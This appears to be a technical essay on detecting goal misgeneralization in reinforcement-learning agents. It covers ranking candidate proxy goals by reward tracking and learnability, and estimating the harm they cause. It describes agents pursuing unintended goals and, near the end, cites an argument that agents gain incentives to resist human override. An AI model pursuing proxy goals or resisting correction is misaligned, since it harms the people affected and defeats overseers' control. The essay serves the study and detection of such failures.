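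A well-trained agent takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once it does so consistently, it can forget the signal, because its location shows which one it saw. Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that made agents slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the correct goal.

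Suppose the candidate is "go to the goal at the end of the current route". An investigator who placed the agent at random points in the maze, with random signals, would find that the candidate failed to track reward about half the time, and might dismiss it. But the candidate never failed in the episodes the agent experienced late in training. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes shortcuts of this kind as effective only along the trajectories the agent typically follows. Measuring them requires the training logs, because the level generator alone doesn't show where the agent went.

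Counting counterexamples can also overstate how much the agent could have learned from them. A CoinRun level with the coin on a side platform is distinguishing by definition, but an agent that always runs past the platform never discovers the reward there. The level lowers its average return without showing it a better behavior. It therefore helps to record how often the agent obtained the reward in counterexamples, as well as how many there were.

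The count can mislead in a different way if only the final part of the log survives. In the experiments by Suau and colleagues, the PPO agents' return in the altered mazes rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on a route. Their early, more varied experience had contained counterexamples, but they had apparently stopped using what they learned from them. A second algorithm, DQN, which trains on stored experience from earlier policies, kept working in the altered maze when it stored the last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000. α therefore depends partly on which experiences the algorithm was still using.

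The early goals that persisted in Brown and Young's mazes are evidence that earlier training counts too, not only the end. A model that predicted their agents' choices from the last stage alone did worse than one that used both stages. When the objects sought in the two stages shared a feature, that feature gained strength, and the feature that was new in the second stage gained less than it otherwise would have.

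In Suau and colleagues' mazes, agents lost something they had learned early, but in Brown and Young's they kept it. The tasks differ too much to say which result is typical, so it seems best to calculate α separately for each phase of training and keep a candidate high on the list if it tracked reward closely in any phase. A candidate that did so in every phase deserves the most suspicion. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one, so not knowing the exact order may matter little.

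### Combinations, small samples and long lists

Some features predict reward only in combination. In the maze with the coloured signal, an agent that still moves at random is rewarded half the time when it reaches the green goal, and half the time when it reaches either goal after a green signal. Neither the goal's colour nor the signal's colour predicts reward alone, but together they determine it completely. An investigator who scores features one at a time would discard both. Checking every pair would prevent this, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs, so it is more realistic to check the pairs that someone has a reason to suspect.

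Small samples are a problem even for a single feature. If 100 training levels contain no counterexample, the true share of counterexamples could still be almost 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A share of 2% was enough to greatly improve results in CoinRun, so 100 levels aren't enough to distinguish a perfect proxy from one that training might well have corrected. Ruling out a share of 1% would take about 300 levels without a counterexample, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000. This is easy if a program can generate and classify levels, but not if someone has to watch recordings.

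Research on language datasets offers a test for features that are sometimes present and sometimes absent. *CKBP v2* and *Competency Problems* both use it to look for words that give away the correct label. For a feature that appears n times, *CKBP v2* (2023) gives the formula

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate of a given label when the word is present and p₀ is the rate to expect if the word carries no information. For an agent, p̂ could be the rate of success in episodes where the feature is present, and p₀ the rate if the feature made no difference.

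Suppose p₀ is 50%. A feature that appears in 10 episodes, 9 of them successful, has a z of 2.5. One that appears in 1,000 episodes, 600 of them successful, has a z of 6.3. The evidence is much stronger for the second feature, even though its success rate is 60% rather than 90%. *Competency Problems* (2021) makes the same point about methods that rank words by p̂ alone, because how large a deviation must be to be statistically significant depends on how often the word appears.

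For agents, n should be the number of independent episodes or levels, not the number of frames, because frames from the same episode mostly repeat the same information. A large z shows only that an association is real. With enough data, even a very weak association will produce a large z, so z can't replace α × d as a measure of how closely the candidate tracked reward.

Small samples are a bigger problem when the list of candidates is long. If 200 candidates each have a true counterexample share of 3% and the investigator checks 100 levels, each candidate has about a 5% chance of showing no counterexample. Around ten of them would therefore look like perfect proxies by luck and go to the top of the list.

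The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. *Competency Problems* applies it to 28,000 words with an overall rate of 1% and still finds a very large number of words that predict the label. *CKBP v2* uses the same method and flags 83 of 3,852 words. For 200 candidates, z would have to exceed about 4.1, which would rule out the feature with 9 successes out of 10 but not the one with 600 out of 1,000.

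A correction this strict suits someone who wants few false alarms. When ranking possible goals, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, while a miss could leave the agent's real goal untested. A candidate that fails the corrected test should therefore stay on the list, marked as uncertain. It is better to check the leading candidates again on a fresh batch of levels. If the ten lucky candidates really have a counterexample share of 3%, each has about a 19 in 20 chance of showing a counterexample in another 100 levels, and all ten would almost certainly show one in another 1,000.

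## Judging whether a network would learn the feature

A feature can track reward perfectly throughout training without the network ever using it. Before building a decorrelation test, an investigator can ask whether the feature is present in the agent's inputs, whether the network could compute it from them, and whether training would favour it over the intended goal. If the feature is absent from the inputs, the agent can't be pursuing it, so the investigator can rule it out. Doubts on the other two points make the candidate less likely but don't rule it out.

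### Checking the inputs

This check has to use exactly the input the network receives. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced their maze's textured background with pure black, black lines disappeared, so no agent in that maze could have been seeking them. Their agents also had no memory of earlier images, so a candidate such as "wait 50 steps, then go to the exit" would fail this check unless something in the image changed with time.

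One feature can stand in for another, so it is easy to rule out too many candidates at this stage. For example, Brown and Young published a picture of a maze with an outer wall that was missing from the image the agent received. The agent could not have learned to head for the outer wall's colour, but it could have learned to stay near the edge, because the edge of its image marks the same boundary. Similarly, in the maze with the coloured signal, location could stand in for the signal, because an agent's location showed which signal it had seen at the start.

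A feature that appears in only some of the images should also stay on the list. Shrinking the original maze images hid line objects about half the time, yet the agents still learned to find lines.

### Whether the network could compute it

To judge whether a network would learn a candidate feature, you can train a network of the same kind to recognise that feature on its own. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, did this for two cues in small black-and-white images. One was a scatter of pixels, spread evenly or gathered in the centre or corners. The other was a combination of three symbols, each a plus or a cross. Both cues used 27 pixels, and either was enough to sort the images into three classes.

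Networks trained on the scatter alone needed about 95 passes through the data, while networks trained on the symbols alone needed about 849. Networks with one layer of 100 hidden neurons reached 99% accuracy on the scatter and 100% on the symbols, so they could compute both. But when Wolnitza and Dellen trained the same kind of network on images containing both cues, it scored 96% on images with only the scatter and 33% on images with only the symbols, which is no better than guessing among the three classes.

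When 23% of the training images had a scatter from the wrong class, the networks learned both cues, scoring 85% on the symbols and 77% on the scatter. A network can therefore be unlikely to learn a slow-to-learn feature when an easier one works perfectly, but much more likely to learn it when the easier one sometimes fails.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured difficulty by network size instead of training time. The researchers looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn a cue with under 1% error on the training images. That network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even the largest network they tried, with about 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation to that standard.

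That failure doesn't show that a larger network would fail too, and an agent may do well in training with only a rough version of a feature. So a negative result should lower a candidate's odds but not rule it out.

### How predictivity and availability interact

A network that can compute two features may still rely on the less predictive one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied this with artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers:

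z_s = y·μ_s + noise and z_c = y·μ_c + noise.

The subscript s marks the potential shortcut, and c the "core" feature that the network ought to use. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two features' noise is 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, so a larger μ makes it more predictive. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 needs about 1.04.

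Hermann and colleagues multiply each of these two numbers by its own *amplification*, a, spread it across 100 inputs in a fixed random direction, and give the network the sum of the two sets of inputs. Raising the amplification makes the feature larger in the input without making it more predictive. Repeating a feature several times has the same effect, so the extra copies of the dish grid in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze were a form of amplification.

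Availability also depends on *nesting*, which is how many layers of processing the network has to undo to recover the feature. Hermann and colleagues vary nesting by passing a feature through a random network with more or fewer layers before adding it to the input. In their experiments, networks favoured the less deeply nested feature.

To see which feature a trained network relies on, they test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many where the two disagree. With decisions ŷ coded as 0 or 1, the measure is

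reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|),

where n is the number of combinations. It is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Because the shortcut carries some real information, even a perfect classifier may make some use of it. Hermann and colleagues therefore define

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

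In Hermann and colleagues' best-known comparison, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, but the shortcut is 64 times more amplified. Networks trained on this data had a clear shortcut bias, which grew with the number of layers. The researchers conclude more generally that a network can rely more on the less predictive feature if that feature is available enough.

A network can have a positive bias without using the shortcut more than the core feature. At these settings, the optimal classifier depends mostly on the core feature, the better of the two, so its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, the value for the one network whose decisions the paper plots, would have a reliance of about −0.14, which means it would use the two features almost equally.

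According to the paper's theory, a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the shortcut overtakes the core feature once it is about 1.24 times more amplified. A shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.6 needs to be about five times more amplified. The rule depends on several approximations and gives only which feature the network is more sensitive to, not by how much, so these figures are useful for comparing candidates but not for predicting behaviour. Purely linear networks do not have this bias.

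Under the rule, if two features are equally predictive, any difference in availability determines which one the network learns. This is usually the case with agents, because the most suspicious candidates have no known counterexamples in training.

Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in images. They trained a standard image network to classify pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours represented the two features. When the shortcut shape covered four times the area of the core shape, the network was biased towards the shortcut even when that shape was less predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when parts of the background were removed or the background was turned grey. An investigator without a better measure of availability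 can start with how much of the image each candidate fills.

### A kernel-based measure of availability

Size is a crude guide, and it doesn't apply to candidates such as "the nearest object". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposes a measure that uses the network itself. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a table K that records, for every pair of examples, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. If a feature is easy to learn, a step on one example with the feature should also move the output in the right direction on others with it.

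To calculate the measure, the investigator marks each example +1 or −1 according to whether it has the feature. If g is the resulting list of marks, then

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖),

where ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are the overall sizes of the list and the table. A higher value means that training should pick up the feature sooner. Lim and colleagues calculate it from 500 randomly chosen training images.

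The experiments tested the measure only on image classifiers. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits with an added colour or corner patch, birds with matching backgrounds, blonde hair in celebrity photographs, and dogs and cats of different colours. In the main experiments, the shortcut had higher availability than the correct label. Enlarging the corner patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability, as it should.

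These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the measure could pick the right feature out of a long list of candidates. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues identified each shortcut from the trained network's predictions, then checked whether the measure was consistent with them. The differences were also small for the photographs, around 0.02, compared with nearly 0.1 for coloured digits.

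The measure missed the shortcut in one experiment, where Lim and colleagues shrank the birds and trained a network from scratch. The network first classified every bird as a land bird, since most of them were. This gave the background a lower availability than the correct label, although the trained network's predictions ended up closer to the background than to the correct label. Low availability is therefore weak evidence against a candidate when the network could have learned another shortcut first.

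The measure also rises when a feature is more closely correlated with the correct label, so an investigator who has already credited a candidate for tracking reward would count some of the same evidence twice. For an agent, the investigator would also have to choose which output to use, such as the probability of an action or the network's estimate of future reward, and no published test guides that choice.

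Hermann and colleagues mention a simpler alternative from earlier work by Hermann and Andrew Lampinen. When two image features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the network's activity before training. Fitting such a classifier requires only a copy of the starting network and some labelled images.

### Why colour wins in one experiment and shape in another

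It would save a lot of work if networks always favoured the same kinds of feature, and experiments by Scimeca and colleagues seem at first to suggest that they do. The researchers trained networks on images of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where these cues disagreed.

Colour was by far the most used cue in all three types of network tested. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost perfectly and scored no better than chance on the other cues. A convolutional network called ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking varied little over 10 random starting points, and it matched the order of difficulty measured by network size. When colour was removed as a cue, size took its place.

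Scimeca and colleagues started with networks that used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters, and resumed training on images where all the cues predicted the same label. When the disturbance was large enough, the networks switched to colour. The researchers argue that networks tend to use simple cues because far more parameter settings produce solutions that use them.

In Brown and Young's mazes, however, shape usually guided agents more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks, but ResNet20 is also convolutional and relied mainly on colour, so the task and the images must matter too. Scimeca and colleagues' networks had to label a single object on a black background, whereas Brown and Young's agents had to find an object among black walls and walk to it. A cross looked the same in every maze, which may have made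 its shape unusually easy to detect. An object's being black did little to attract agents, presumably because the walls were black too.

Even "shape over colour" holds only on average. In the model that Brown and Young fitted, rings and pluses both had a strength of 6.1, compared with 4.8 for blue and 2.8 for green, but hollow diamonds had only 1.4. The yellow-line agents complicate this further, because their apparent preference for colour came largely from the channel each had used to detect its target.

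An investigator should measure availability again with the agent's own architecture and images rather than copy a ranking from another network or task. This usually takes less work than testing candidates in the wrong order.

### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict what an agent would pursue from its training alone, which is close to what an investigator needs. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then retrained copies of each agent on eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. A further 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The paper counts 190 unique training pipelines, the same as the number of agents trained with a second object.

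Every agent then faced the same 276 test environments. Some objects in them had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between the objects, so the choices could have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were mostly coherent, since the preference scores described earlier identified the favourite in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This figure doesn't measure how well training history predicts those preferences, because the scores come from watching each agent choose.

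For prediction from history, Brown and Young built a separate model called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by 10 numbers, w, the same as the number of colours and shapes. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ · S w,

and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. S is the *saliency matrix*, a 10 × 10 table that all the agents share. It determines how quickly training raises the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. The model simulates each training stage by adjusting w until the trained object reaches a target value.

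If w starts at zero, training on an object φ gives another object φ′ the following fraction of the target value:

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

SSᵀ acts as a measure of how similarly the network treats two objects. The table shows the results of applying this formula to Brown and Young's fitted matrix and extending it to two stages, with the second stage starting where the first ended. The trained object has a value of 1.

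| Training | Blue object of the last trained shape | Red plus |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows match the behaviour of the real agents, which mostly followed shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond.

The last row shows why earlier training matters. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has 0.42 of the target value because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.58, and some of that goes to redness again. The cross shape therefore gains much less value than it would have from a fresh start, as also happened in the real agent trained this way.

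A learned preference can also persist when the old and new targets have nothing in common. An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond, and then a cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents trained on a wider variety of features tended to pursue more kinds of object. Reward usually dropped when the target changed, but sometimes it didn't, because the agent was already seeking a feature of the new target.

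The model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when its predictions included the chance of the agent reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when they covered only the choice between the two. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%. Brown and Young measured these accuracies on the same data they used to fit the models. However, when they held out a quarter of the training pipelines, the full model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Assuming that every outcome was equally likely gave an error of 0.368.

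A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. This suggests that an investigator could train small agents on short programmes and use them to judge a longer one. But fitting S requires many agents and a complete list of features. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which doesn't fit candidates such as "the nearest object" or "the object that another agent is following".

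### Variation between random seeds

Two agents with the same architecture and training history can end up pursuing different things. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their results can't show how often this happens. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed determined both the network's starting parameters and the levels it was trained on.

The most extreme cases came from the 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each agent 11 choices between two objects, with 1,000 levels per choice. Agent-439 was the only capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single primary colour, but was strongly drawn to purple lines.

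One case in 512 is a rate of about 0.2%, although a true rate of up to about 1% is also consistent with it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched their results for anything unusual, so the chance that an agent is odd in some way is higher than the chance of this particular oddity. Small experiments will usually miss such agents. If one agent in 512 shows a behaviour, training 10 agents gives only about a 2% chance of seeing it.

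Seeds probably matter most when several features are almost equally available. The yellow-line agents could use either of two colour channels, and they varied widely in which one they used. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, one cue was much simpler than the rest, and nearly all the networks used it. When two candidates are about equally easy to learn, an investigator can infer little from another seed's result about which one the agent being tested has learned.

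### Turning the evidence into a rough probability

Nobody seems to have published a way to convert these measurements into the probability that an agent pursues a particular candidate. An investigator can still make a consistent estimate with a simple method from Bayesian statistics. They give the intended goal a weight of 1, assign every other possible main goal a weight relative to that, and divide each weight by the total.

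The table shows a made-up example for an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. None of the three candidates had a known counterexample in training.

| Possible main goal | Evidence | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese (intended) | – | 1 | 14% |
| Go to the top-right corner | small networks learned it much faster than the cheese | 4 | 55% |
| Go to the largest open space | small networks learned it about as fast | 1 | 14% |
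| Go where the number of nearby walls is even | small networks barely learned it | 0.25 | 3% |
| Something not on the list | – | 1 | 14% |

The weights are judgements, so it is worth doubling and halving each one to see whether the order changes. Candidates that swap places easily should count as tied. A candidate should get a lower weight if pursuing it would have noticeably reduced the agent's reward in training, especially if the reduction is greater than the agent's measured shortfall.

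The row for unlisted goals keeps the other probabilities from looking more certain than they are. In a second experiment, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all indicated the label. The networks were almost always right when the three cues agreed, but none of the cues fully explained the networks' predictions when the cues disagreed. The researchers suspected that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled.

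Training several small agents and counting how many follow a candidate gives better evidence than comparing learning speeds. If k out of n agents follow it, a standard estimate of the probability that the next agent will too is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 10 agents, the estimate is about 8% if none follows it and about 83% if nine do. The small agents need to see images like those the real agent sees, because even changing the background altered agents' choices in the simplified maze.

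### Pretrained models

These estimates change, sometimes greatly, when the agent starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned from other data. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A network that started from random parameters came to depend on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes dogs and cats, depended more on the animal itself. The availability measure also reversed, and in the pretrained network it was consistently higher for the correct label.

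Pretraining doesn't always favour the intended feature. In the experiment with bird photographs, the pretrained network correctly identified about 93% of water birds on water backgrounds but only 47% of those on land. Hermann and colleagues also found that changes to the background affected an ImageNet network when they trained only a new output layer. Pretraining did reduce the problem in their experiments, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore some variations in images.

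An investigator should therefore measure availability on the pretrained model as it was just before the agent's own training began. Measuring it on a randomly initialised copy of the same architecture could rank the candidates wrongly. Asking whether the network could compute a feature also becomes less useful, since a large pretrained model can probably compute most features a person would think to list.

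Earlier training can also give one behaviour a head start. In Barzdukas and colleagues' mathematical model, when several policies earn equal reward, any initial lead keeps growing. If pretraining has made a model likely to follow a candidate, later training that rewards the candidate and the intended goal equally may strengthen that tendency. Sampling the model's behaviour before the later training would show whether such a lead exists.

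Agents that start from the same pretrained model also share what it learned. Ten agents trained further with different seeds might all pursue the same candidate because of that shared start, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about an agent built on a different pretrained model. The experiments with pretrained networks here all used image classifiers, and we don't know how far their results carry over to agents built on language models.

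## Estimating the harm if the agent pursued the feature

One of two equally likely candidates may deserve testing first because pursuing it would destroy something, while pursuing the other would only waste a few seconds. An investigator can estimate this harm without knowing whether the agent has either goal, by building a policy that definitely pursues the candidate, running it in the situations the agent will probably meet, and measuring how much intended reward it loses. Nobody seems to have published this as a step in ranking candidates, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide most of the components.

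### Running a policy that pursues the candidate

If the candidate's rule is simple, the investigator can write the policy by hand. A mouse that always goes to the corner needs only a shortest-path algorithm. For a more complicated candidate, the investigator can train a copy of the agent with the candidate's rule as its reward, in environments like those in deployment. This is practical for small games, since ordinary training runs in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes took 40 to 60 minutes on one GPU. In a richer environment, training could take more compute than the decorrelation test, and the investigator would have to settle for a rough hand-written policy.

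The estimate is then

harm = β × r,

where β is the share of deployment situations that are distinguishing for the candidate, and r is the policy's average regret in those situations.

Suppose the cheese will be away from the corner in 30% of the mazes where people use the mouse. In those mazes, the best possible return averages 0.95 and the corner-seeking policy averages 0.25, so r is 0.70. The harm is 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 per maze. Another candidate, "stay close to the walls", might be distinguishing in 80% of mazes but only slow the mouse down, so r is 0.04 and the harm is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 per maze. Going to the corner is over six times as harmful, although it fails less often.

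β is usually the weakest number, because the deployment hasn't happened yet. It is better to try a range. If β for the corner could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the harm is between 0.07 and 0.42, which is still more than 0.032, so the order holds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels. That is a good way to detect a failure, but it would put the harm here at 0.70 instead of 0.21.

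If a candidate doesn't fully determine the agent's behaviour, the investigator can calculate the harm for each possible version, as with the average loss in training, and keep the range. For such ties, Neth suggests a worst-case analysis in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which takes the outcome with the lowest true value among those that are equally good by the proxy.

Regret compares the agent with a perfect one, but that isn't always the relevant comparison. Neth distinguishes *ideal proxy loss*, measured against the best possible outcome, from *actual proxy loss*, measured against the status quo. A mouse that sits in the corner has a large ideal loss but no actual loss, because nobody would have fetched the cheese without the mouse either. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent that followed a bad leader through the coloured spheres also had an actual loss, since it would have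 done better by standing still. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs both figures.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

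Collecting useless keys did only modest damage by itself. The agent still opened as many chests, so it lost only what the game deducts for delay. The damage was worse in episodes where the agent pursued the keys in its own inventory, because it left some chests unopened. The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how much of the drop came from each behavior or what the best possible return was, so their figures aren't enough to calculate the regret.

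The harm can depend heavily on the setting, as a made-up example shows. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, each test maze has ten keys and three chests, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. A chest opened on step s is worth 0.999^(s−1). Suppose the best policy opens the chests on steps 15, 30 and 45, while a policy that collects all ten keys before opening any chests opens them on steps 90, 100 and 110.

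| Change to the game | Best return | Key collector's return | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 2.72 | 7% |
| The episode ends after 100 steps | 2.91 | 1.82 | 38% |
| The episode ends after 80 steps | 2.91 | 0 | 100% |
| Each step of delay costs 2% instead of 0.1% | 1.72 | 0.41 | 76% |
| A new key appears whenever the agent takes one | 2.91 | 0 | 100% |

The proxy goal is the same in every row. The real agent sometimes visited chests along the way, so it would probably lose less than this strict collector.

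The last row is an instance of a more general problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In its simplest example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a state with a large reward, and then takes a long time to get back to where it can try again. If the large reward is 100 and the whole circuit takes 102 time steps, an agent that repeats the circuit earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per time step.

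Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate state. Under that function, staying there yields 5 per step, while going round yields only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of environments where this happens. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can easily return to states that help it get there but give much less reward than average. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In the original key-gathering game, the keys run out, so the agent eventually has to move on to the chests. Their theorem covers only the simple example, and it concerns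 faulty rewards rather than goals learned from a correct reward. Still, when a candidate is a step towards the intended goal, it makes sense to check whether the agent could repeat that step forever.

### What the average leaves out

Average regret can be low even when the worst outcome is permanent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid world where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent learned to chop quickly, its reward peaked, and then it drove the trees to extinction. Only much later did it learn to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never recovered. An evaluation that stopped at the peak would have shown almost no harm from chopping as fast as possible. The harm run therefore has to last long enough for the consequences to appear.

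Rare disasters are hard to find by sampling. If an agent pursuing a candidate feature destroys the equipment in one situation out of 10,000, and returns run from 0 to 1, the disaster adds at most 0.0001 to the average harm. That is far less than the 0.032 for staying close to the walls. The investigator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster once. It is more efficient to build the dangerous situations deliberately and record the worst outcome next to the average.

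Harm can also grow with capability. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. A crude hand-written policy may get stuck before it does much damage, making the candidate feature look safer than it is. If a stronger policy, or one with the tools the agent will have in deployment, does more harm, the estimate should be the higher figure.

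Regret also leaves out harm to people whose interests aren't part of the reward. If other people in the building need the keys, an agent that takes all ten would lock the others out, but its regret in the first row of the table would still be 0.20. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal in distinguishing situations is reliable, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. The investigator should list the people affected and assess the harm to them separately.

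Finally, some goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the incentive to avoid human override comes with whatever goal the agent acquired, even if its designers intended something benign. If so, this consideration increases the estimated harm for most candidates but does little to rank them. It may still help distinguish goals that an agent can finish from goals that it can't. Switching off a mouse that is already sitting in the corner doesn't interfere with its goal, but switching off a key collector with five keys left to fetch prevents it from getting them.

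An investigator can estimate this harm by interrupting a policy that pursues the candidate feature partway through and measuring how much proxy reward it loses. This estimate matters only for agents that can anticipate an interruption and do something about it, which the maze agents presumably could not.

### Whether an incomplete goal can do unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that optimising an incomplete goal can lower true value without limit. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. For a system that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The agent's goal includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources such as users' attention. The argument has five steps:

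1. Suppose the agent has settled on the best state by its own goal, and some attribute that the goal omits is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering that attribute would free some resources.
3. The agent could spend those resources on an attribute that its goal includes, and do better by its own goal.
4. So the state wasn't the best after all. In the best state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.
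5. If the minimum is low enough, the loss outweighs anything the agent gained.

Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y. True value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the agent maximises x alone. x can never exceed about 4.32, however far y falls. True value ends at about 4.25 if y can't go below 0, −5.7 if y can fall to −10, and −996 if y can fall to −1,000.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true value is continuous and always rises when any attribute rises. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called this unjustified. The assumption excludes anything that people want only in moderation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume compactness, which roughly means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than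 any given level. Neth objects that this rules out every measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy could clearly do harm even if value had such a limit.

The minimum matters as well. If y cannot fall below 0 in the example, an agent that starts from x = y = 2 raises true value from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts from x = y = 3 lowers it from 6 to 4.25. The theorem covers only where the optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there.

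Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. It implies that the agent will miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. It implies that full optimisation will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. Neither condition requires unlimited harm, and an investigator can try to judge whether Actual Balance holds.

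For a trained agent, the argument's weakest assumption is that the agent optimises completely. The CoinRun agent ran to the right-hand end, but nothing suggests that it would have sacrificed everything else to get slightly further. A more capable agent might optimise more completely. I would therefore use the argument to raise questions about each candidate, not to forecast the harm: what else do people value that uses the same resources, how low could it fall, and would that be worse than the present?

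The harm also depends on how soon someone would notice it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep an agent useful by updating its goal at regular intervals, provided that it changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and doesn't waste resources. A loss of 0.21 per maze adds up to 210 a day if the mouse runs 1,000 mazes a day, so a candidate whose effects would stay hidden for a month should rank higher than one whose effects would be obvious within an hour.

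### How harm affects likelihood

A harmful proxy goal can also be less likely, because training penalises it more. The penalty is α × d, where α is the share of counterexamples in training and d is the average loss in those counterexamples. The table applies this to the two candidates from the first example, assuming that each candidate's average loss is the same in training counterexamples as in deployment.

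| Counterexample share in training | Stay close to the walls (loss 0.04) | Go to the corner (loss 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.07 |

Where there are counterexamples, training pushes against the corner goal 17.5 times as hard. Without them, it doesn't push against either goal, so a disastrous goal is as likely as a harmless one that is equally easy to learn.

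Training is likely to have removed an alarming candidate only if the agent met situations in training where pursuing it did similar damage and the reward fell as a result. An agent trained with the cheese always near the corner could still go to the corner and get no reward in a maze with the cheese on the far side. Training also doesn't discourage harm that leaves the reward unchanged, however often that harm happens.

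A policy can lose far more in deployment than in training. With α at 0.01, β at 0.9 and C at 0.8, the policy in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment.

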